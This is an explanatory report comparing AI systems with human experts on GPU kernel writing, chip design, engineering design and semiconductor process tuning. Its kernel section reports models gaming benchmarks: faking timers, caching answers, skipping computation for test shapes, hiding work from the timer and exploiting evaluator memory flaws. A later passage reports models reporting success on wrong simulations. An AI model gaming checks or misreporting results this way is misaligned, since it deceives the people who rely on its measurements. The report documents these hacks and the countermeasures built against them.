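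Hume tried to replace the test with a difficult problem from his own work, about rearranging data on a chip. Opus 4.5 solved that too when it had longer to think. He suspects it had seen many similar problems in training. He then wrote puzzles for a tiny, deliberately strange set of instructions, and people did better than Opus 4.5 on those. Its advantage in ordinary kernel work may therefore be due in good part to the many published examples.

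### How kernel scores get inflated

A slow baseline can make a mediocre kernel look fast. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models on KernelBench. Under the usual rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. But under those rules PyTorch doesn't use Tensor Cores, the parts of the GPU designed for multiplying matrices. One line of code turns them on, with negligible loss of accuracy for most AI work. On chains of operations, this change alone reduced GPT-5.5's ratio from 1.67 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch.

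Zhang and colleagues also added hidden tests. The usual test inputs are all between 0 and 1, so a kernel for ReLU, a calculation that replaces negative numbers with zero, can pass by returning its input unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that did this whenever the input had the test's shape, for an apparent 374-fold speedup. The hidden tests included negative, larger and much smaller numbers, and any kernel that got them wrong was rejected. With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup over all the problems fell to 0.88, and no other model did better. Of its correct kernels, 28% needed more memory than PyTorch, which could make them unusable on a busy GPU.

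The models in this study wrote five separate kernels per problem without being able to run or time them first, so the result is a poor guide to how well agents that can do so would perform. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes a system that uses measurements from the GPU to improve its kernels. The system produced correct kernels for all 250 problems, and its kernels for single operations were on average 1.56 times as fast as a default PyTorch setting.

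However, agents with access to the timing process have more ways to cheat. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced very large speedups from a system that wrote kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. It soon withdrew claims because the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code. Stanford Scaling Intelligence describes one such trick, in which a kernel does nothing and the evaluator reads the correct answer that the reference program left in memory. In other cases, a model writes a kernel but never calls it, and uses an existing library instead.

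On SOL-ExecBench, NVIDIA rejected 589 of its own agents' submissions (14.5%) for such behaviour. The most common violation was calculating at lower precision than the problem required. Other submissions replaced the timing function with one that reported shorter times, or saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed run. Some moved the work to a separate GPU queue that the timer didn't measure.

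The hardware bound catches only the crudest cheating. A kernel that appears to multiply the two matrices from the earlier example in 0.05 milliseconds cannot have done the work. But if a legitimate kernel would take 20 times as long as the bound, one that cheats could appear 10 times faster and still be slower than the bound. SOL-ExecBench therefore also gives each run fresh inputs at new memory addresses, clears the GPU's cache and checks whether anyone has altered the timer. A language model checks the submitted code for suspicious patterns, and people review any program that might become a new baseline.

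These checks may still not be enough. Cursor's kernels beat doubleAI's in a few cases, and doubleAI claims that reward hacks explain the largest of these wins. doubleAI is a competitor, but Cursor's entry had passed through the benchmark's evaluator, so if the claim is right, the evaluator missed the hacks. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, gives credit only when it can trace the measured running time to the submitted kernel, so submissions that hand the work to an existing library get no credit.

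*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into the software that serves a real language model, then measures how quickly the model responds and whether its answers are still accurate. A kernel that returns old results soon makes the answers wrong, and the timer runs in a separate process that the kernel can't reach. Even real speedups look much smaller when measured this way. When Cursor put its 84% faster attention kernel into SGLang, a widely used serving program, the first word of a reply arrived 3% sooner. The kernel accounts for 2% to 5% of the time spent reading a prompt, so the speedup should save at most about 2.3%, and the rest may be measurement noise.

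## How much better are chips designed with AI?

On circuits that engineers had already tuned, the best published gains from using AI are between a few percent and about 15%. One startup claims a more than fourfold gain for a new kind of processor, but only in simulation and against a rival it doesn't name. The most disputed results concern AlphaChip, Google's system for arranging the parts of a chip. Google calls its layouts superhuman, but outside researchers who ran the public version found that people did better on most of the larger designs.

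### From specification to layout

Chip design starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast it must be and how much power it can use. Architects decide which parts the chip will have and how data will move between them. Engineers then describe the circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which defines what each part does at each tick of the chip's clock. RTL code looks much like an ordinary program and is often written in SystemVerilog.

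Synthesis software translates the RTL into a list of small ready-made circuits, called standard cells, and the connections between them. Layout software places the macros, which are large components such as blocks of memory, and then the standard cells. It also distributes the clock signal and routes the wires. Engineers can measure the design accurately only after layout, because long wires slow signals and use power. The company then sends the design for manufacture, a step called tape-out.

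Designers judge a chip design by its power, performance and area (PPA). Performance usually means clock speed or work done per second, and area largely determines what each chip costs to make. Engineers can trade one for another, for example by making an adder faster but larger. A single percentage for PPA therefore means little without the formula used to calculate it. If a company divides performance by power times area, a 14% gain could mean 14% more performance alone, or an improvement of about 4.5% in each of the three.

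### Changes to circuits in production

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its models had improved Jalapeño, its first custom chip, which runs language models. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes cut the standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit, which performs many calculations in parallel, and by 10% in the matrix unit. These are quality ratios of about 1.15 and 1.11. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Other savings came from sharing hardware between functions and from dividing calculations differently between clock cycles.

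The changes worked in the manufactured chip, which is better evidence than a simulation. But OpenAI doesn't say how long its engineers had spent on the circuits before the models improved them, so the 13% and 10% may not be gains over circuits that experts had already tuned.

The savings also apply to individual blocks and not to the chip's total area, as Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, Jalapeño has 64 core slices, each paired with its own section of memory, and separate networks to connect them. If the standard cells of the vector and matrix units each took up a fifth of the chip, the two savings together would shrink the chip by 4.6%. Performance gains are limited in the same way, as Amdahl's law describes, because better arithmetic circuits don't speed up calculations limited by memory.

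OpenAI's work with AMD is a harder test because AMD had already optimised its designs heavily. An OpenAI model rewrote the SystemVerilog code for circuits in AMD's flagship GPU design. The model used software from Synopsys, a maker of chip design tools, to check that each new circuit behaved like the old one and to estimate its PPA. OpenAI reports PPA improvements of up to 14% but doesn't give the formula behind that figure. Hardwareluxx warns that it does not mean the whole GPU will be 14% faster.

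AMD has put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacture and saved others for future versions. This strongly suggests that the circuits work and are worth having, but it doesn't confirm the 14%. OpenAI says explicitly that AMD verified the results only for its next flagship CPU, where the gains across key blocks were below 10%.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI didn't name the models it used for AMD or say whether it had adapted them for the work. The companies haven't identified the chip generations either, and *OpenAI ускорила разработку чипов AMD* (2026) reports that they gave no absolute figures for individual blocks. The two companies have a financial interest in each other's success. Under an agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced, it can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, partly depending on AMD's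 share price.

OpenAI describes the AMD gains as "roughly a year of progress" in less than five months, which implies a speed ratio of at least 2.4. It doesn't explain how it arrived at a year. It may have used AMD's usual rate of improvement, since it mentions no team that attempted the same work without AI. It also doesn't give the number of engineers or the computing cost, so outsiders can't calculate a cost ratio.

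Jalapeño's schedule suggests a similar speed ratio for a much larger project. The chip went from first RTL to tape-out in nine months, and Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that 18 months to two years had been normal. The ratio is therefore 2 to 2.7, but it compares one project with Ho's estimate for the industry. Ho also gives much of the credit to a very talented team, which used AI throughout. The nine-month design still left room for improvement, since a later revision reportedly delivered up to 25% more performance per watt.

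Google has disclosed even less about a circuit that AlphaEvolve designed for the next generation of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called the design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that engineers built it directly into the silicon. Google DeepMind says it now uses AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design, but it doesn't say which circuit this was, how large the gain was or which human design it replaced.

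### Designing a small processor from written requirements

Production work shows what models can contribute alongside engineers, but not how much one model improves on another. OpenAI measured that improvement on two open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both use RISC-V, a freely available set of instructions for processors. PicoRV32 is designed to be compact, and Ibex runs inside a security chip called OpenTitan.

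In the first task, each model received a core's existing RTL and had to increase its throughput, the number of instructions it can complete per second. In the second, the model received written requirements and templates for connecting the core to the rest of the system, and had to design the core. The evaluator calculated throughput by multiplying the instructions completed per clock cycle, measured on programs hidden from the model, by a synthesis tool's estimate of the maximum clock speed. A design that needs 2 cycles per instruction instead of 3, but makes each cycle 20% longer, has 1.25 times the throughput.

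A design scored zero if it gave wrong results or took up more than 16 times the area of the original core. The best throughput OpenAI observed on each core scored 1.0. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs across both tasks and several spending limits. With about 112,000 tokens per run (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores. All five models scored higher when they designed a core from the requirements than when they improved the existing one.

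OpenAI's explanation for this is that a new design could leave out features of the existing core, such as performance counters and additional instructions, that did little for speed on the test programs. The second task was therefore easier, and OpenAI can't say how much of the difference this explains.

The test also differs from commercial design in its generous area limit. A core with 4 times the throughput and 16 times the area does a quarter as much work per unit of silicon, but the score doesn't reflect that. OpenAI suggests requiring the missing features, lowering the area limit and checking the timing after physical synthesis. OpenAI reports no human entries, so the results compare models with each other and give no performance ratio against an expert.

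Agents still fail most tasks on at least one harder test. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6% on a benchmark released in October 2026. The result comes from ChipAgents, a startup that sells chip design software. The agent's multiplier over human engineers could still be high if engineers working under the same limits would score lower.

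### A new architecture, tested in simulation

Also in November 2026, the Californian startup Architect Labs announced Frostbite, a general-purpose processor that it says its AI agents invented, designed and verified. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core of similar size, averaged over 25 programs. The company says it can't name that core for legal reasons. Nobody has manufactured Frostbite, so its figures come from simulation.

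An ordinary processor spends energy working out which instructions depend on each other. Frostbite instead runs programs as interaction nets, a model of computation from 1990. A program becomes a network of connected nodes, and the chip computes by replacing pairs of them. The pairs never overlap, so the chip can process them in any order or all at once. For example, finding a way to place five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another takes 3,183 small operations, but the longest sequence that must run in order has only 262. On average, about 12 operations are ready at any time.

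The agents tested their ideas on a software model that ran about 200 times as fast as a simulation of the RTL. The model's power estimates were at first wrong by up to almost 250%, but an automated process corrected them until they agreed with the circuit design to within 5%. The agents then tried 58 ideas and kept 37. People had chosen which programs the processor needed to run well.

| Programs | Frostbite's performance per watt, relative to the unnamed core |
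|---|---|
| All 25 | 4.59 |
| 10 used during design | 6.02 |
| 15 held out until the end | 3.83 |
| Best result (image convolution, held out) | 23.12 |
| Worst result (recursive Fibonacci, held out) | 1.15 |

The 3.83 figure is the fairest summary, because the agents couldn't tune the design to those 15 programs. It is more than a third lower than the result on the other ten, but most of the advantage remained. The result still depends heavily on which programs are chosen. Convolution suits Frostbite because it consists of many calculations that can run at the same time, while the Fibonacci program gained only 15%.

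The conventional core is also fairly easy to beat. It starts at most two instructions at a time, in program order, whereas faster processors rearrange instructions to avoid waiting. Architect Labs plans to compare Frostbite with such processors and to use standard benchmarks. If another design were 3 times as efficient as the conventional core on the held-out programs, Frostbite would be about 1.3 times as efficient as that design.

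Clock speed estimates can change a lot before a chip is manufactured. Frostbite's fell from 800 MHz in early synthesis to 500 MHz in the final layout. OpenAI's RISC-V test used clock speeds estimated at synthesis, so those designs might also lose speed in layout, possibly by different amounts.

### Percentages on old designs, multiples on new ones

The gap between AMD's 14% and Frostbite's 4.59 is weak evidence of which AI system is the better designer. OpenAI's model had to preserve the exact behaviour of circuits that specialists had optimised, on a chip whose instructions and overall structure were already fixed. Architect Labs' agents, by contrast, could change the instructions, the memory and the way programs run. Frostbite also doesn't have to run existing software unchanged, as most commercial processors must.

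ArchAgent, a system that Berkeley researchers built on AlphaEvolve, shows the effect of the baseline more directly because the method stayed the same. It designed rules for what a processor's cache should discard. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, it took two days to beat the best previous rule by 5.3% on recorded workloads from Google's multi-core machines. On an older set of single-core tests that researchers had already worked on heavily, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%, about a fiftieth as much improvement per day. People still supplied many of the ideas in both cases.

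Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, argues that much larger gains remain because human teams try perhaps 50 to 100 designs per generation, less than 0.001% of the possibilities, which implies at least 5 to 10 million possible designs. But the number of untried designs doesn't show how many of them are good. If design scores followed the bell curve used earlier for repeated attempts, the best of 10 million random designs would score only about 1.22 times as much as the best of 100. Skilled architects also don't choose at random, so the designs they try are probably better than random ones.

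The argument is stronger for designs that work on a different principle, since these may not belong on the same curve. Sankaralingam, a researcher at NVIDIA, focuses on architecture, where such changes are possible, though they are much harder to make in a finished block of RTL. Frostbite is the kind of result we would expect from his argument, but it won't be good evidence until there is a manufactured chip and a comparison with a stronger competing design.

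### AlphaChip and the dispute over its baselines

AlphaChip works on a later stage, the placement of macros. It places them on a grid one at a time, and other software then positions the standard cells. AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning from a quick estimate of the layout's quality:

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

All three terms are scaled, and a lower cost is better. With this formula, AlphaChip doesn't have to complete every layout and measure its power, performance and area.

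*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) was the first description of AlphaChip by Google's researchers. They compared it with an academic program called RePlAce, layouts that a production team had refined over several weeks, and simulated annealing, an old search method that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less and less often. A 2021 version in *Nature* claimed that AlphaChip matched or beat human layouts on all key measures in less than six hours. If the human team took three weeks, the speed ratio would be 84. The six hours covers only placement, so it isn't comparable with the "months or years" that people need to design chips, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026).

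In the main outside test, a group at the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2023 that simulated annealing and human experts did better than AlphaChip. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the group hadn't run the method properly. It had not pre-trained AlphaChip on other chips, which they consider the system's main advantage. On one processor, a version without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in 6. They also said the group had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, and had stopped some runs too early. Its test designs used 45 and 12 nanometre manufacturing technologies, whereas Google's used technologies below 7 nanometres.

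Goldie and colleagues also described a blind study inside Google in 2020. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 times, lost 4 times and tied 3 times. It beat another 15 times, lost once and tied 4 times. Licensing terms prevented Google from publishing the comparison in detail, so the margins are unknown. *Nature* investigated the criticisms and kept the paper, adding only an addendum in 2024. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that critics objected again that September, when Google named the system AlphaChip and repeated its claim that the layouts were superhuman.

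The San Diego group then repeated its experiments to answer these objections and reported the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). A peer-reviewed journal accepted a revision of the paper in December 2025. The group used the pre-trained version that Google had released, collected experience with ten times as many processes as before, doubled the recommended training and added 7-nanometre designs. The table gives the results on these designs. Each number is the human layout's wire length divided by the other layout's, so a number above 1 means the method used less wire than the human.

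| Design | Macros | AlphaChip | Simulated annealing | Cadence's commercial tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 133 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| BlackParrot | 220 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| MemPool Group | 324 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.06 |

Layouts with shorter wires did not always have better timing. On Ariane, the human layout had the longest wires of the four but the best timing. Across three designs and three manufacturing technologies, annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases, but AlphaChip had better timing in most cases. Human experts did better overall than AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger designs. They spent less than 12 hours on each design, so their layouts were much less polished than the human layouts in Google's original comparison, which took weeks.

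AlphaChip also used far more computing power. For BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre technology, the group counts about 21,500 processor-hours for AlphaChip, 896 for annealing and fewer than 3 for Cadence's tool.

Some of these results may be due more to a poor cost formula for scoring layouts than to a poor search. Among 30 of AlphaChip's better layouts for Ariane, Cheng and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the formula's score and the worst timing error in the finished design. The correlation with wire length was 0.40. Comparing only good layouts tends to lower correlations, but these results suggest that AlphaChip could keep improving its score without improving the chip.

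The new tests address most of the objections. They still used half as many GPUs and half as many processes to collect experience as the *Nature* paper. Cheng and colleagues argue from Google's publications that this slows the runs without making the results worse. On the one 7-nanometre design Google has made public, their AlphaChip runs reached a lower cost than Google's reference result, so they were probably using the system correctly. Annealing reached a cost about 1.5% lower still.

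Google's strongest evidence is its own use of AlphaChip, which supplied 10, 15 and 25 layouts for three successive TPU generations. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, and the team had little reason to accept inferior layouts for such valuable chips. AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks than on the public designs because Google pre-trained it on 20 TPU blocks. But Google hasn't released the blocks or the human layouts, so outsiders can't check the ratio.

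People on both sides have commercial interests. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run Ricursive Intelligence, a chip design startup valued at $4 billion, which says AlphaChip contributed to four TPU generations. They criticise Igor Markov, a prominent AlphaChip critic, for not disclosing that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the *Nature* results as of November 2025. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement? (2026)* still treats human quality as a target. It proposes learning the scoring rule from experts' layouts, because placement quality also depends on factors that AlphaChip's formula leaves out, such as power delivery.

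## How does AI compare with engineers designing physical products?

Engineers test most of their designs in a simulator because they can't build every version, and AI systems do the same. In one simulated contest, a language model designed slightly better rockets than an experienced competitor, after about 300 times as many attempts. In two studies of ordinary work with design software, the best model succeeded only a fifth to a third as often as a human expert. The largest ratios come from metal parts that NASA designed by computer and then built. NASA says they are about three times as stiff for their weight as human designs.

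### When a simulator stands in for the product

The method is the same as in the searches for algorithms and kernels, except that a simulator evaluates each design by predicting how it will behave. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) applies this method to 47 engineering tasks with industrial-grade simulators. GPT-5.4 was the most reliable of eight models, but the tasks were hard for all of them.

For solid parts, engineers usually use finite-element simulation, which divides a part into thousands of small blocks and calculates how each one deforms under load. A simulation can take hours, so a designer may be able to test only tens of designs, whereas AlphaEvolve can test thousands of programs.

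In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra use 15 simulations to improve a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that doctors expand with a balloon to hold a blood vessel open. Magnesium dissolves in the body, but it tears more easily than the metals in permanent stents, especially at the bends in the mesh. Astra could change about 1,650 values in the design. After each simulation, it could look up the strain at any point and analyse the results with its own code.

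Astra reduced the strain in the stent's most strained bends by 32%, for $19 in model fees. Tosca, an industrial program for refining shapes, reduced it by 10% with the same number of simulations. Tosca makes small changes to a surface, while Astra also changed the stent's proportions, for example by making the straight sections a fifth longer. When Tosca started from one of Astra's early designs, together they reduced the strain by 20%. Language models also beat Tosca in 9 of 12 runs on a plate with a hole in it, an example that comes with Tosca. On a single bend with only four values to choose, a conventional optimisation method did about as well as some of the models.

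These results don't give a performance ratio over engineers, because the comparison was with software and the original stent was an open research design, not a leading commercial one. Starostina and colleagues add that an expert might get much better results from Tosca with different settings. Settings made a difference in *Agentic Optimization* (Mashak and Schrum, 2026), where five language models chose and configured standard optimisation algorithms for engineering problems. Three of the models did better overall than every algorithm in its standard form, sometimes by running the same algorithm with better settings.

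A simulated gain can shrink when the simulation becomes more realistic. The stent simulation left out crimping (squeezing the stent onto the balloon) and the damage that builds up in the metal. Starostina and colleagues ran one of Astra's earlier designs through a fuller simulation, which took 39 hours instead of two. There, the design reduced strain by 14% rather than 25%. The worst spot had 63% less damage than in the original stent, but damage passed a critical level in 8.6% of the metal, compared with 7.0% in the original. Crimping also took about 16% more force.

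Searching for the best design makes such errors worse. If a simulator overrates some designs and underrates others, the highest-scoring design is likely to be one that it overrates. An optimiser can also move into conditions for which the simulator has no data. In Tosca's run from the original stent, the strain at one point rose to 2.7 times the highest value in the material data. The simulator assumed that stress stopped rising beyond that value, so the stress that Tosca was set to reduce did not reflect the extra strain. Tosca's own measure improved by 39%, but the strain in the bends did not improve after the third simulation.

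Language models can make similar mistakes. When Starostina and colleagues removed the physical labels from the data, Astra moved one of the stent's links away from an artificial support that existed only in the simulation. With the labels, it made a sensible change to the bends. People still wrote the simulation set-up. When language models had to write one for a simple bar, the weakest models accepted simulations that measured the wrong thing and reported success.

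### One rocket designer against several models

*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) compared language models with a person on two rocket design tasks. The models and the person chose the motor, dimensions, materials, fins, parachutes and launch angle. Both tasks used RocketPy, a flight simulator that had predicted the peak altitude of several real flights to within 2%.

In the first task, the rocket had to reach 3,048 metres (10,000 feet). Accuracy counted for half the score, and the rest depended on cost, landing speed, sideways drift and whether the rocket stayed in one piece. In the second, it had to land on a target about 5.7 kilometres away, and accuracy counted for three quarters of the score. The person had several years' experience of university rocketry competitions, made ten attempts and received the same feedback as the models.

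| Designer | Altitude score | Ratio to human | Landing score | Ratio to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, best attempt | 76.6 | 1 | 91.6 | 1 |
| Best general model | 75.7 (Claude 3.7) | 0.99 | 71.8 (o1) | 0.78 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 80.0 | 1.04 | 95.6 | 1.04 |

On the altitude task, the general models started ahead of the person. Claude 3.7's first design scored 63, while the person's scored 44. But the person learned faster from the simulations and reached 76.6 on the fifth attempt. Claude levelled off just below that score, even with 30 attempts.

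Simonds then used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with the rocket's score as the reward. The model overtook the person after about 3,000 simulations. The ratio of 1.04 therefore compares about 3,000 attempts by the model with ten by the person, and Simonds acknowledges that a person with more attempts, or a team, might have done better. One student competitor is also a weaker baseline than a professional aerospace engineer.

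The scoring formula makes the landing results look closer than they may have been. The trained model's best rocket landed 12 metres from the target, but a rocket that missed by 283 metres would have lost only 3.6 more points. A real rocket might not land as close as 12 metres, because an error of 2% in peak altitude is 61 metres on a 3,048-metre flight, and real wind is less predictable than the simulated wind. Only test flights could show whether the trained model's rockets are really better.

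Newer models probably learn more from simulations than those Simonds tested in early 2025. Astra's predictions of the stent's strain were off by 0.010 to 0.020 in its first round and by at most 0.0035 from the fourth round on. To check that Astra was using the results, Starostina and colleagues swapped the strain readings between bends. Astra then usually predicted the highest strain at the bend where the swapped readings were highest.

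*Alpha-RF* (2026) describes a system that designs radio-frequency filters, circuits that let some radio frequencies through and block others. Its designs were comparable or superior to those of experienced engineers, and design time fell from hours to seconds. If an engineer takes two hours and the system takes ten seconds, the system is 720 times as fast. It is this fast because it predicts how each circuit will behave with a neural network instead of a slower simulation. Someone has to train that network first, so the speedup is more useful to a company that designs many filters than to one that needs a single filter.

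### Ordinary work in design software

Before engineers can simulate or make a part, someone has to model it in computer-aided design (CAD) software. A good CAD model records the steps and dimensions used to create the shape, so another engineer can change a hole or a wall later. A model that nobody can edit may be of little use, even if its shape is right.

*neuralCAD-Edit* (Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy, 2026) compared three AI models with humans at editing CAD models. Ten designers, each with 8 to 13 years' experience, requested changes as they would from a colleague, typing some requests and making others by talking, pointing and drawing on the screen. A second designer and the three AI models carried out the changes, and five experts rated each result. The experts accepted 78% of the human's work and 25% of GPT-5.2's, a ratio of 0.32. The other two AI models did worse.

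The grader made a large difference. When GPT-5.2 graded the same work, it accepted only 45% of the human's edits and 30% of its own, which would raise the ratio to 0.67.

*CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of work, with 200 tasks in the open-source program FreeCAD. The agents saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. The best agent, GPT-5.4, completed 17.5% of the tasks, while a human expert completed 87%, a ratio of 0.20. No agent completed any of the machining planning, finite-element simulation or technical drawing tasks.

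The interface explains only part of this. On 50 of the tasks, Dong and colleagues let seven models use typed commands instead, and the best model completed 16% of them. The most common failure was producing a file with the wrong internal structure, so an engineer could not edit it properly.

Neither comparison included the newest models, and models are improving quickly at some CAD tasks. In *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85% at rebuilding parts from engineering drawings, up from 63% for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 scored only 40% on tasks that required building a part from a written description and then modifying it, and all 13 systems tested failed the same five of the 30 tasks.

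These scores compare AI systems with each other, so they don't show whether the newest models have caught up with engineers. Designs get partial credit for their shape and dimensions, so the scores aren't success rates either. Ten wrong or missing dimensions reduce a design's score to zero. Opus 5.5 scored zero on a plate with 86 dimensions because 12 failed the check. The test's creators work for gNucleus AI, which develops AI for CAD.

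GPT-6 Astra scored 57% overall, and each task cost about $3 and took about 14 minutes. At that price, an engineer might find even a flawed design useful as a first draft, if checking and fixing it took less time than starting from scratch.

### Parts that NASA has built

Ryan McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, uses commercial software to design brackets, mounts and other structural parts. An engineer enters the requirements, the software develops a shape over many rounds, and automated machines make the part directly from the CAD model. Popular Science's *NASA is using AI to help design lighter parts* reports that engineers have used such parts in balloon observatories, space weather monitors and space telescopes.

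McClelland (2022) reports that the process cut development time and cost more than tenfold and improved structural performance more than threefold. In an interview with NASA, he said that performance here means stiffness relative to weight. NASA's *Generative Design* says that the parts weigh up to two-thirds less than traditional ones and have stress factors almost ten times lower than an expert's parts.

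The stress figure comes from software analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a physical test. It also doesn't mean the part is ten times as good, because a bracket that is already strong enough gains little from lower stress. On a spacecraft, where mass is expensive, the weight saving is more useful than the lower stress. All these figures come from NASA or from McClelland, who developed the process, and they don't include the time the human experts spent on their versions.

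The speed ratio depends on how much of the work it covers. In Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware*, McClelland says people may complete a new version every week or two, while the software completes about one a minute. That is a ratio of at least 10,000, but development as a whole is about 10 times as fast. People still have to set the requirements, check the result and have the part made. His *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* says an experienced user can design a simple part and check it by finite-element analysis in as little as a day.

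McClelland also says the algorithms "need a human eye" because they sometimes make structures too thin. An engineer can prevent this by adding a minimum thickness to the requirements, but only after recognising that the software needs one.

NASA's factor of 3 is much larger than the gains of up to 14% on AMD's circuits, probably because engineers spend far less time on a bracket for a single instrument than on a circuit that goes into millions of chips. An engineer who could spend months on the bracket might close much of the gap with the AI.

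### Physical ceilings

For many machines, physics limits how much any designer could improve on the best existing version. Carnot's limit applies to engines that turn heat into work. The largest share of the heat that they can convert is

1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Betz's limit says that a wind turbine can capture at most 16/27, or 59%, of the energy in the wind that would otherwise pass through the area its blades sweep. There is a similar limit for ordinary solar cells, which have a single junction between two layers of semiconductor.

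| Machine | Highest possible efficiency | Good machines achieve | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas power station burning at 1,600 °C | 84% | About 64% | 1.3 |
| Wind turbine | 59% | 45% to 50% | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Single-junction solar cell | 32% | 29% | 1.1 |

Shannon's limit is the highest rate at which a communication channel with a given bandwidth and noise level can carry data without errors. Good modern codes need very roughly 20% more signal power than the theoretical minimum. Removing that waste would raise the data rate only slightly on a clear channel. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, 20% more power raises the limit by 4%.

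A whole system can have much more room for improvement than its main machine. *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* separates conversion devices, such as engines and motors, from passive systems, such as buildings and vehicle bodies, which determine how much useful energy people need. For example, if a pump pushing water around a closed loop of pipe is 75% efficient, replacing it with a perfect pump would reduce the energy needed by a factor of 1.33. Making the pipes 30% wider would reduce it by a factor of about 3.7, because friction in a pipe falls with roughly the fifth power of its diameter. With both changes, the system would use about a fifth as much energy.

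An AI that suggested wider pipes would get a high performance ratio only if the human design used narrow ones. Engineers already know that narrow pipes increase friction, and may have chosen them because they cost less or fit the space.

A limit on one kind of machine may also not apply to a different kind. A single-junction solar cell wastes much of the sunlight because some of it has too little energy to produce a current, and some has more than the cell can use. Multi-junction cells stack several materials that each absorb a different part of the spectrum, so the single-junction limit doesn't apply to them. *Photovoltaic energy conversion* (2010) puts the limit for solar conversion in general at about 90%, roughly three times what the best single-junction cells achieve. A system that only adjusted the thickness of the layers in a single-junction cell could never reach 90%.

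The automated searches in this section mostly improve a known kind of design. The rocket designers chose from a list of commercial motors, and Astra could not change the number of rings in the stent or which bends the links joined. At the end of its run, Astra listed "different attachment topology" among the changes the rules did not allow. Removing such restrictions would give an AI more room to invent, but its designs might behave in ways the simulator was not built to predict.

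## How does AI compare with people in manufacturing?

In manufacturing, engineers plan a process and tune its settings, and then people or machines do the physical work, such as loading parts, welding or sewing. In a controlled experiment on tuning, an expert working with an algorithm cost half as much as the expert working alone, although algorithms working alone usually did worse than the expert. The makers of two general-purpose factory robots say their robots are 20% to 50% as productive as people at physical work, but machines built for a single task have been far faster than people for decades.

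### Tuning a step in chip-making

Chip factories cut tiny holes into the layers on a silicon wafer by plasma etching, in which an electrically charged gas eats away the areas a mask leaves exposed. To get holes of the right shape, an engineer has to find a suitable recipe, which is a combination of settings such as pressure, power, temperature and gas flow. Each test costs more than $1,000, so engineers typically try only about a hundred of the trillions of possible recipes, which leaves an algorithm very little data to learn from.

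In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) at the equipment maker Lam Research compared six engineers with doctorates against three algorithms, using a simulator of one etching step with 11 settings. Each had to find a recipe that met the targets for the etched hole, without knowing how the simulator worked. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, plus $1,000 for each batch of recipes. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the targets.

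The best engineer, who had more than seven years' experience, reached the target for $105,000. Senior engineers spent roughly half as much as junior ones to make the same progress.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the result and uses it to choose the next test. They started with 32 random recipes and no knowledge of etching. Kanarik and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times and stopped each run once its cost matched the expert's. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert. The group let one other run continue, and it reached the target for $739,000, a cost ratio of 0.14.

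The engineers progressed quickly at first but slowed near the target, where they had trouble meeting all the requirements at once. Kanarik and colleagues therefore tried handing the algorithms the expert's early results and a narrower range of settings chosen by the expert, who then had no further say. With the earliest of five handover points, the algorithms still lost more often than they won. With the third, the best algorithm reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, including the expert's tests, for a cost ratio of 2.0. Later handovers cost more because the expert was paying for tests that no longer helped the algorithm much.

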